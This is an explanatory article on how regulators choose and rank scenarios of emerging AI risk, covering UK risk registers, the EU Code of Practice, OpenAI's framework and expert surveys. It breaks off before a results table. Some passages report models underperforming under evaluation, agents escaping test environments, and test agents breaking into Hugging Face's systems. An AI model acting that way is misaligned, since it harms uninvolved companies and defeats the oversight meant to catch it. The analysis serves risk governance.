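# Choosing and ranking scenarios of emerging AI risk in time for regulators to act

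## What it means to assess an AI risk before it appears

Anticipatory assessment of AI risk means judging a possible harm from artificial intelligence before it happens. Assessors describe how the harm could come about, estimate how likely and how large it is, compare it with other possible harms, and give the results to people who can act on them, such as ministers, regulators, emergency planners or managers in the companies that build AI. Governments already do this for floods, pandemics and power cuts. The practice is new for AI, and much of it concerns general-purpose AI, which means models or systems that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

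Regulators need time to study a danger, choose a measure and put it into force, so they will act late if they start only after the first harm. But if they start earlier, they have less evidence to work from.

### The terms, in one invented example

Suppose developers are working on AI models that could set and adjust medicine doses for patients at home, with no doctor checking. Nobody offers this service yet. A health regulator worries about this scenario. A developer builds a model that is good enough, clinics let it run on its own, an update causes it to overdose people with weak kidneys, and 5,000 patients end up in hospital before anyone spots the pattern.

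| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The source of a possible harm | A dosing model that can go wrong |
| Scenario | A described chain of events from an AI capability or failure to a harm | Model, unsupervised use, faulty update, overdoses |
| Likelihood | The probability that the scenario occurs within a stated period | About 11.5% in the five years from January 2027 |
| Severity | The size of the harm if the scenario occurs | 5,000 hospital admissions |
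| Arrival date | The date from which the harm could first occur | January 2029, when the first services open |
| Lead time | The time between choosing the scenario for assessment and its arrival date | 24 months, if the regulator chooses it in January 2027 |
| Action time | The time the regulator needs to assess, decide and put a measure into force | 30 months |

Risk is the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, as defined in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, and in the EU's AI Act. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also draws on an older definition by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Under this definition, a probability always belongs to a particular scenario, so an overdose in one clinic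 and an overdose in every clinic at once need separate probabilities.

Touzet and her co-authors, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, stress the difference between hazard and risk because they think the AI field blurs it. Most published estimates measure what a model can do. A high score on a dosing test describes the hazard, but it doesn't show how many clinics would use the model unsupervised or how quickly a pharmacist would notice something odd. They treat a capability score as one input to a risk estimate, which must be expressed in units of harm and probability.

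The likelihood in the table depends as much on the period assessed as on the danger. If the chance of a catastrophic update is 4% in each year that the services run, the probability over the five years from January 2027 is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, because the services run for three of those years. Over two years it is zero, because the period ends as the services open. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts, on the grounds that malicious threats change faster. An AI-enabled attack that first becomes possible in the third year would fall outside the two-year period.

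Exposure begins when the services open. At 4% a year, the overdoses might not happen for decades, but they could happen in the first month, so the regulator has to be ready when the services open. It will not be, because the rule needs 30 months of work and only 24 are available, which means it takes effect six months too late. Some schemes combine this shortage of time with other factors. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts AI risks by consequences and by urgency, where urgency rises with how often a harm occurs, how fast it can spread, and how little time remains to intervene. This is a reasonable way to decide what needs attention, but it can understate the urgency of a case like this one, in which the harm is rare and the regulator is already behind.

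### From a list of harms to a decision

Assessing an AI risk before it appears takes six steps. Assessors list the harms they can think of. They choose the ones they have the staff to study and write each out as a scenario. They estimate each scenario's likelihood and severity, then rank the scenarios. Somebody with authority decides what to do about the ones at the top, which may mean a ban, a compulsory test, a stockpile or a decision to wait. Afterwards the assessors review the whole exercise, because the facts will have changed. For example, if a developer announces a trial, they might move the expected arrival of the dosing scenario a year earlier.

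The order of the middle steps matters. In an older Cabinet Office method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials first agreed on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Departments then received a spreadsheet for entering likelihood and impact (the British term for severity). Touzet and colleagues explain that scenarios fill gaps in the picture that numbers leave, while decision-makers need the numbers to weigh one measure against another.

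Developers of the most advanced models follow a similar sequence if they sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with part of the AI Act. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, signatories identify the large-scale risks that stem from their model, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and repeat the process. For every risk they identify, they write scenarios, then gather outside information, test the AI model, and model and estimate the risk. They complete the full cycle at least once before putting a model on the market and run lighter tests at set points during development.

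In that cycle, a developer compares each risk with a fixed threshold to decide whether it is acceptable, and does not rank the risks. A government with 95 entries in its register and one budget has to decide which to address first, so it needs a common scale for comparing them. This difference explains much of why developers and governments produce such different documents.

### Who makes the assessments

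National risk assessors have the longest practice in judging risks before they appear. In the United Kingdom, each government department is responsible for the risks in its field and judges their likelihood and impact, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* sets out. Panels of outside and in-house experts then challenge the results. The full assessment is classified, but the government publishes a version of it, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

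AI fits awkwardly into this system because the UK government built it around sudden emergencies. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method, alongside 25 others, in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Departments must also show how chronic risks worsen the sudden events in the register. AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, for example. An official who wants to know how worried to be about AI therefore has to read two documents that use different methods.

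AI safety institutes are government bodies that test models and study what they might do. The UK AI Security Institute has no regulations to enforce. It helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has commissioned biological threat tests from SecureBio, a contractor that now builds similar tests for the European Commission (SecureBio, 2026).

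The European Commission's AI Office has a law to enforce, the AI Act. It receives developers' reports under the Code and hires outside experts to help check them. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender for technical assistance has five lots on particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. In each lot, contractors hold workshops with the Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons lot, which includes SaferAI.

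It is less clear whether the Office can look far ahead. When the Commission published the Code, the independent chairs who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, because staff had urgent deadlines to meet. The chairs asked for a foresight unit.

Developers know the most because they see the training data, the internal test results and the unreleased models. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will manage risks as its models improve, and it typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that trigger specified safeguards. Developers also have a commercial interest in what an assessment finds,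 because a firm that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

### Why floods and aircraft faults are easier

Flood assessors have river levels going back many years and a fair idea of how water behaves when it leaves the channel. The Environment Agency can estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that climate change could raise the figure to 8 million by 2050. Aircraft engineers know what each part is for, because somebody designed it, and can test it against a numerical standard of reliability.

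Neither kind of knowledge carries over well to AI. Assessors have few past events to count, and for some scenarios none. They also have no blueprint to work from. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal values until its output fits the data, and Touzet and colleagues point out that this leaves them without a first-principles account of how it works. Computer scientists cannot yet give the numerical assurance that an aircraft regulator would demand.

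Emerging AI risks differ in how much precedent they have. British assessors can put the likelihood of a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet seen at 5–25% because there have been pandemics before. Some AI scenarios also have precedents. Fraud and hacking were recorded long before AI, so an assessor can ask how much AI adds to a known rate. There is no such record for a scenario in which AI systems escape human control, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for risks from future capabilities as a mix of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

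The speed of AI progress is a further difficulty. The same authors found that in about a year, coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, went from reliably completing tasks that take a human under 10 minutes to reliably completing some that take half an hour. Major legislation typically takes years. Regulations can also become outdated as quickly as risk estimates. For example, some rules identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them, but developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which these rules do not count.

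A model's test scores may also fail to predict how it behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though they scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. Both findings matter to the dosing regulator, because a model could pass every examination and still give patients unsafe advice.

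Tests of AI systems can err in either direction, which makes the error hard to correct for. They often overstate how useful a system is in practice, but they can also understate its capabilities, because some models perform worse under evaluation than elsewhere and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Autonomous agents can also escape their testing environments, and *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) mentions recent incidents involving agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google.

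### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, risk adopting measures that are ineffective or harmful and that may prove hard to remove. Those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm from AI in the meantime. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not say which error is worse.

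In the dosing example, the regulator could err either way. If it bans unsupervised dosing now, patients who live far from any doctor lose a service that might have been safer than what they have. If it waits for the first mass overdose, it starts a 30-month process with 5,000 people already in hospital, and the services keep running without a rule.

The dilemma is more severe when the action time is longer. If the regulator already had the power to suspend a service within a week, the harm from waiting would be awful but limited to something like one bad update. A fast suspension is not enough when nobody can undo the release. Some developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and cannot recall it afterwards, so a suspension could stop the service in clinics but would leave the downloaded copies in circulation. The case for acting on weak evidence is therefore strongest where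 measures are slow and the harm is hard to reverse.

The Code of Practice leans towards early action. Its signatories recognise the precautionary principle for large-scale risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and accept that they should extrapolate from current trends when identifying them.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé distinguish risk from uncertainty by what an assessor can estimate. With risk in the strict sense, the assessor can quantify both likelihood and severity. With uncertainty, the assessor cannot reliably estimate one or both. In their example, we may know that advanced AI helps with certain cyber tasks but be unable to say how much more frequent or damaging hacking will become across an economy.

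Deep uncertainty goes further. It is a state in which the parties cannot agree on probabilities, or cannot list the possible outcomes at all.

The health regulator faces a risk when it assesses an ordinary infusion pump with ten years of fault records. It faces uncertainty about the AI dosing service if its experts agree that an overdose is the harm to fear and put the yearly chance somewhere between 1% and 10%. It would face deep uncertainty if the developer's engineers said 0.1%, the hospital doctors said 30%, and no available data could change either group's mind, or if nobody had listed the harm that eventually occurred.

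A scenario can pass from one of these states of knowledge to another as evidence comes in. It can also be in two at once. The regulator may know quite well what an overdose does to a patient but have little idea how often the model will cause one. A ranking tends to hide this difference, because a guess and a measured rate look alike once both are numbers in a column. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, describes its figures as a summary of expert belief, as opposed to "calibrated real-world frequencies".

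Touzet and colleagues think most uncertainty about AI is epistemic, meaning it comes from incomplete knowledge, and they expect careful scenario modelling to reduce it. They also think some uncertainty will remain as long as developers keep building models the way they do now.

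## How assessors choose which scenarios to study

If assessors leave a harm out when they choose which scenarios to study, nobody estimates it, ranks it or spends money on it, however good the rest of their work is.

Some assessors keep only the risks they consider likely enough. Others work from a fixed list or apply a set of criteria for inclusion. A third group describes several possible futures and asks what each would mean for policy. A newer proposal is to ignore likelihood at this stage and pick scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible.

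### Keeping what seems likely enough

A likelihood filter sets a horizon, which is how far ahead the assessment looks, and a floor, which is the likelihood below which a risk drops out. Critics object to both in the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public register. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. They rely on an article from 2018 and a House of Lords report from 2021.

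The researcher Sam Hilton made a more detailed version of the claim in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a submission to the Lords inquiry. Hilton drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and wrote that officials had shortened the horizon from five years to two in 2019. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also asked ministers to look well beyond two years in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. Hilton was an affiliate of the centre, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

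The government's 2026 publications only partly confirm this account, because the two-year horizon now applies only to malicious acts. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives the period as the next two to five years.

The likelihood floor is harder to check. The UK government's guide to the 2026 register sorts likelihoods into five bands, and the lowest covers anything under 0.2%, with no lower limit. A risk with a yearly likelihood of 1 in 100,000 has a likelihood of about 0.005% over five years, a fortieth of that band's upper limit. Officials could still be applying the old floor in the classified assessment, and readers of the public version couldn't tell. Mengesha and colleagues are therefore right about the horizon for attacks and out of date about the horizon for accidents, and their claim about the floor is unconfirmed.

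The dosing example shows how much the time horizon can affect a scenario's rating. A faulty update is an accident, so British assessors would use the five-year period and place the scenario in the second-highest band. If a criminal planned to tamper with the update instead, the assessors would use the two-year period and find a likelihood of zero, although the model, the patients and the arrival date are the same.

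Mengesha and colleagues also object that the UK treats AI as a chronic risk, and the current guide confirms that it does. The Cabinet Office (2023) restricted the register to discrete events that may need an emergency response, to make it more usable for emergency planners, and moved chronic, slow-building risks to a separate process. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the register covers AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which does include such scenarios, but he gave no details of them (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

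Filtering scenarios by likelihood keeps the list short, which is useful in practice. Some civil servants Hilton interviewed doubted that decision-makers would engage with any risk that was not concrete and imminent. Hilton also accepted that a short time horizon can suit fast-changing threats.

The objection is that the filter works only if somebody can estimate the likelihood reasonably well. For an unfamiliar danger, whether anyone studies it then depends on something close to a guess. Hilton found that officials relied heavily on recent similar events when making these estimates. They added volcanic ash to the national assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s already pointed to the danger. They added disinformation in 2020, after it had led people to attack 5G phone masts.

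Assessors filter a second time when they choose which version of a risk to write down. The reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out highly unlikely extremes, but where the extremes begin is not obvious. Hilton quotes an official source that set the worst case for pandemic influenza at what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". If officials chose it that way, the scenario partly described the health service's capacity, and later users of the register read it as a description of the disease.

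### Working from a list or a set of tests

Under the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, developers consider a fixed list of risks and also search for others. The list names four risks that every signatory must treat as present, even if it considers them remote: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

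Signatories start with five broad types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list what their model could do under each type, using outside research, data on their own and similar models, records of serious incidents and near misses, and information from the AI Office. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk on the list. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The Code also lists features that help qualify a risk as systemic, such as speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off further risks.

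For every risk that survives, signatories must write scenarios. The Code says very little about how. Its one-sentence duty calls for "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail to the developer. This sentence matters a great deal, because signatories build their risk models on these scenarios and then estimate probability and severity from the models. A company could write one scenario for cyber offence, in which a criminal gang uses its chatbot, and give a careful estimate for it without ever considering an attack by the model itself. The AI Office can challenge the choice when it reads the company's report. Outsiders mostly cannot, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. (A separate duty, to estimate when future models will reach higher risk tiers, concerns timing.)

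OpenAI uses entry tests. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company tracks a category of danger only if it meets five conditions:

- Somebody can describe a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Researchers can measure the capability with tests that follow the danger closely.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
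- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost without frontier AI.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three categories met OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed others, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, among its "research categories", which it studies without the capability thresholds it sets for tracked categories.

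The condition that a danger be measurable is the most debatable of the five. It makes sense for a company that wants to tie safeguards to test results, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But it can also keep a danger off the tracked list because the science of testing for it is immature, and these are often the dangers that people understand least.

The dosing scenario would probably not qualify under either scheme. The Code requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and an ordinary model could run the dosing service. The scenario would also have difficulty meeting OpenAI's novelty condition, because a fault in conventional pump software could already overdose large numbers of patients. Excluding it is reasonable if health regulators are monitoring the same danger under other laws, but if each body assumes that another is doing so,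 nobody will write the scenario.

Lists are predictable, outsiders can check them, and a company under commercial pressure cannot quietly remove an entry from a list that somebody else wrote. But lists go out of date. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also assumed that these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

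### Describing whole futures

In the summer of 2026, the Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, published five scenarios for AI in 2030. According to *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026), the office wants officials to use them to make policy more robust. A team can ask whether a planned rule would still work in each scenario. The scenarios describe states of the world rather than chains of events that end in a harm, so "worlds" is a clearer name for them.

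Mengesha and colleagues compared their own 29 severe AI scenarios with all five worlds. They found that each scenario could happen in at least two of them, but only about 14% fitted the world called Slow Burn. Although the coding was a rough first attempt, the result suggests that the choice of scenarios depends heavily on which world an official expects. Someone who expects Slow Burn could dismiss most of the severe scenarios without examining them.

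To build its scenarios, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors that could change a major policy or investment decision. They cut these to nine by removing factors that mainly cause, or mainly result from, the others. They dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The remaining nine include whether AI agents can do routine office tasks reliably, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether a method exists for keeping AI systems pursuing their developers' goals, and whether the US, the EU, China and others have signed a binding agreement.

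The researchers treated each of nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical worlds.

The account explains four of the exclusions:

- AI does not speed up AI research threefold, and nobody has a reliable method for keeping AI to its developers' goals. The researchers thought that AI systems would be less capable and less autonomous in such a world, so the missing method would matter less.
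- The US and China race for AI supremacy although AI is not speeding up research.
- One developer leads by at least a year and the US leads China only narrowly, with no international agreement.
- Powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale.

These four rules alone reduce the 512 combinations to 210. The last rule removes a quarter of all combinations. The researchers say they applied it because they considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted a manageable number of worlds, not because they thought the excluded combinations were unlikely.

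That choice is defensible for a team that wants to show policymakers what could go wrong, but it leaves a set of scenarios in which powerful downloadable models always lead to large-scale misuse. The centre defines large-scale misuse as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a shift of more than 3% in an election result. A minister who relied on these scenarios to judge open release would never see a case where it goes well. The centre published its reasoning, so readers can at least see the gap.

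Scenarios that describe whole future worlds are good for exposing assumptions about politics and the pace of progress, but they are less useful to an official who has to decide what to stockpile or which test to require. Mengesha and colleagues make this criticism of the British set, though they accept that exploring possible futures may be a necessary first step.

### Choosing scenarios for their differences

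Mengesha and colleagues propose that assessors choose a set of scenarios that covers the widest possible range, instead of asking which scenarios are most likely. They start with four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological harm and AI-enabled cyber attack. For each class they pick three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes, giving eight possible combinations of answers. They then look for a published scenario to fit each combination and, if several fit, keep the most severe.

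The team chose its axes from a set of six. For cyber attacks, they are intent (whether somebody wants the harm), concentration (whether few or many actors have the capability) and autonomy (whether the AI takes the decisive step or a person approves it). The table shows the eight combinations, with an invented example of each.

| Intent | Concentration | Autonomy | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
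| Intended | Few actors | AI acts | A state sends its own AI agents against a rival's power grid |
| Intended | Few actors | Person approves | The same state has an officer approve each attack |
| Intended | Many actors | AI acts | Criminal gangs leave AI agents to extort companies unsupervised |
| Intended | Many actors | Person approves | Gangs use AI to prepare attacks and launch them by hand |
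| Unintended | Few actors | AI acts | One developer's security agent goes beyond its task and attacks a supplier |
| Unintended | Few actors | Person approves | An engineer approves a faulty AI-written update that disables a bank |
| Unintended | Many actors | AI acts | Security agents at thousands of firms mistake one another for intruders and cut off services |
| Unintended | Many actors | Person approves | Programmers everywhere accept AI-written code that contains the same flaw |

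A committee using the grid has to consider all eight rows. If it were simply asked to name the worst AI cyber risks, it would probably fill its list with the first four. The other classes use different axes. For biological harm, they are intent, concentration and whether the actor has the authority to use the capability for that purpose. For loss of control, they are concentration, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself.

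The method does not remove bias, and its inventors do not claim that it does. A different team would choose different classes and axes. For example, none of the six axes separates models still under test from those already on sale, or covers how quickly harm occurs. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the bias is at least visible, because the team commits to its questions before it collects any scenarios. They choose not to weight scenarios by likelihood, and admit that this is not neutral, because a class with more scenarios then counts for more.

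The paper also gives inconsistent scenario counts, 28 in one place and 29 in another, when four classes of eight should give 32. If the team left some combinations empty, readers need to know which, because the promise to fill every combination distinguishes this method from hand-picking.

There is little evidence so far that the method works. The team rated the capabilities governments would need in each scenario. The ratings varied about as much within a threat class as between classes, so the team concluded that the axes matter more for planning than the class labels. But it had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and it presents the results as illustrative.

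### How the choice shapes what follows

The US government once based its emergency planning on 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Planners derived a national list of required capabilities from these scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this skewed the list towards terrorism and away from other threats, and that the scenarios kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

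Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, so any ten that a planner ranked highest would have included at least seven of them. Even a perfectly accurate ranking would have led to a budget that reflected the earlier choice of which scenarios to include.

The UK's pandemic preparations show the same effect with a single scenario. Pandemic influenza topped the national register from 2008 to 2020. Officials also listed emerging infectious diseases, but expected them to cause no more than 100 deaths. In a January 2023 debate, Lord Arbuthnot compared that figure with about 211,000 deaths from Covid-19 (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

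Hilton found that the Department of Health's decision to build its strategy around influenza affected the measures it considered, its stockpiles and its plans for vaccine development. The department considered isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, but said little else about slowing the spread and nothing about lockdowns. Mengesha and colleagues add that the planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would pass on the disease. Isolating the sick does little to prevent those infections.

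How much the choice of scenario was to blame is debatable. Mengesha and colleagues write that the gap made the response ineffective, which is a lot to attribute to one planning assumption. Hilton's account is more careful. The civil servants involved thought the evidence justified their 2017 estimates, but Hilton cites academic papers from the time warning that other pandemics could kill millions. Hilton also describes the influenza plan as rigid, and a more flexible plan might have worked better against a disease it wasn't written for.

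The Cabinet Office now says that its worst-case pandemic, once based on influenza, covers all five routes of transmission. This is an improvement, but it doesn't correct the assumption that misled planners, which was that infected people feel ill. A disease can spread through the air with or without symptoms, so a planner could consider all five routes and still make that assumption.

Planners can limit the damage from a bad choice of scenarios by preparing for consequences that many scenarios share. The British guide recommends this and gives national stockpiles and expert response teams as examples of help that does not depend on the cause of an emergency. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords report, the cyber security professor Tim Watson supported listing specific dangers but warned that people who optimise for the list often damage their general ability to cope.

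### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Written as a scenario, agents with hacking skills are tested, the test fails to contain them, and they break into a company that had no part in the test.

The table sets out the nearest thing to this scenario in six published schemes.

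| Scheme | Published | Nearest content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Cybersecurity as a tracked category; autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories |
| Worlds from the Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | Capable agents, with or without a method for keeping AI to its developers' goals |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Cyber offence and loss of control as listed risks |
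| Government Office for Science worlds | Summer 2026 | General conditions in 2030 |
| UK National Risk Register | 14 July 2026 | Cyber attacks; AI as a chronic risk |
| Scenario grid by Mengesha and colleagues | August 2026 | Unintended attack, few actors, AI acts |

None of the five that came out before the break-in became public describes this whole chain of events, though most contain parts of it under separate headings.

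The UK register comes closest to covering the harm. Its 2026 edition added several digital risks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one of them, an attack on policing systems that could compromise investigations and put lives at risk. But the register divides risks into malicious and non-malicious, and an AI agent that attacks a company without any person wanting it to fits neither type well. The science department's AI register may have contained something closer, since it covers loss of control, but Jarvis's answer is too general to show whether it did.

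The Code comes closest to identifying the cause of the break-in. It tells signatories to consider offensive cyber capabilities, the ability to operate autonomously and the ability to evade human oversight as sources of risk. A developer who combined these three and asked what could happen during a test would have arrived at a similar scenario. The Code also requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days if a model's involvement led to it, and the rule expressly covers cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies itself out of secure storage. The drafters clearly thought such events were possible, but they left it to each company to develop the scenarios.

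In July 2026, no method could reliably keep AI to its developers' goals. If AI was also not yet speeding up research threefold, the break-in happened under a combination of conditions that the Centre for Future Generations had set aside because it expected AI to be less capable and less autonomous under them.

The event fits the fifth row of Mengesha and colleagues' cyber grid, but they deserve little credit for foresight. Their paper appeared a month after the event. More importantly, every possible cyber attack fits somewhere in the grid, because each question has only two answers, which together cover every case. A more useful test is whether a team filling in that row beforehand would have written a scenario of this kind. The tie-breaking rule makes that less likely, because the team keeps the most severe scenario for each combination, and the lowest severity level is harm on a national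 scale. A much more severe scenario would replace a break-in at one company.

The other schemes also favor very large harms. OpenAI's conditions call for thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the Code requires a significant impact on the EU market. These limits keep attention on the worst outcomes, as intended, but they also exclude smaller events that could show how a larger one might begin. One incident cannot establish how often smaller events give such warning, and an assessor who studied every small failure would have no time for catastrophes. It would still be easy to add a rule that each catastrophic scenario must include a smaller early version.

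Signatories to the Code must take serious incidents and near misses into account when they next list their risks. The scenario should therefore enter their assessments now, much as volcanic ash entered Britain's after two eruptions.

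## Ranking AI risks by likelihood and severity

The usual way to rank scenarios is by expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity, or the average harm if the same situation played out many times. The dosing scenario has a likelihood of about 11.5% over five years and a severity of 5,000 hospital admissions, so its expected harm is about 575 admissions. Suppose the regulator also worries about an AI booking system that might send urgent patients to the wrong clinic, with a likelihood of 40% and a severity of 900 admissions. Its expected harm is 360 admissions, so the dosing scenario ranks higher although it is much less likely.

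According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and severity, then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

Most dangers have more than one possible outcome, so assessors multiply the harm in each by its probability and add the products. If a faulty update had a 10% chance of causing 5,000 admissions and a 1% chance of causing 60,000, the expected harm would be 500 + 600 = 1,100 admissions, with more than half coming from the rarer outcome.

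### The risk matrix

Multiplying likelihood by severity requires numerical estimates, and assessors often cannot agree on them. A risk matrix uses bands instead. Assessors place each risk on a grid by choosing a likelihood band and a severity band, each usually numbered from 1 to 5. The risks nearest the corner where both are high rank first. Some organisations also multiply the two band numbers to get a score between 1 and 25.

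Using bands has practical advantages. A committee that can't agree whether a chance is 7% or 12% may quickly agree that it lies between 5% and 25%, the second-highest likelihood band in the British register. The whole grid also fits on one page.

The drawback is that very different risks can fall in the same cell. One cell might combine that British likelihood band with a severity band of $100 million to $10 billion in losses. A risk at the bottom of both bands has an expected loss of $5 million, while a risk at the top of both has an expected loss of $2.5 billion, 500 times as much.

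Multiplying likelihood and severity band numbers can give very different risks the same score. With five bands for each, a risk in the highest likelihood band and the lowest severity band scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a risk in the lowest likelihood band and the highest severity band also scores 5. Suppose the lowest severity band covers losses under $10,000 and the highest starts at $100 billion. The expected loss from the first risk is then below $10,000, while a 0.1% chance of the second gives an expected loss of at least $100 million. Band numbers only show order, so their product doesn't measure harm.

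### How the Delphi study worked

Most earlier surveys asked experts how dangerous AI is as a whole. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to compare AI risks with one another. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The largest group worked at universities, 12 worked in government, and nine worked for companies that develop the most advanced models. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers report that it had no influence on the results.

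The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. These range from loss of privacy to environmental damage from data centres. Each category contains many scenarios. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with a commercial chatbot.

In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and repetition removes disagreements that arise only because somebody misread a definition. In September 2025 the panel's experts gave their first ratings and could add reasons. In October and again in November, they saw their colleagues' answers and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed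 all three rounds.

Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they had relevant expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to September 2030. They did this under two assumptions about policy. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

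MIT FutureTech has published the definitions of the five levels, which cover ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
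| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A risk that costs $5 billion therefore gets the same level as one that costs $5 billion and also kills 50 people.

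The researchers then calculated a mean severity for each risk by multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results. For example, one panellist rating unfair discrimination by AI systems put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm, which gives (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 4) = 3.3.

### What the experts estimated

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

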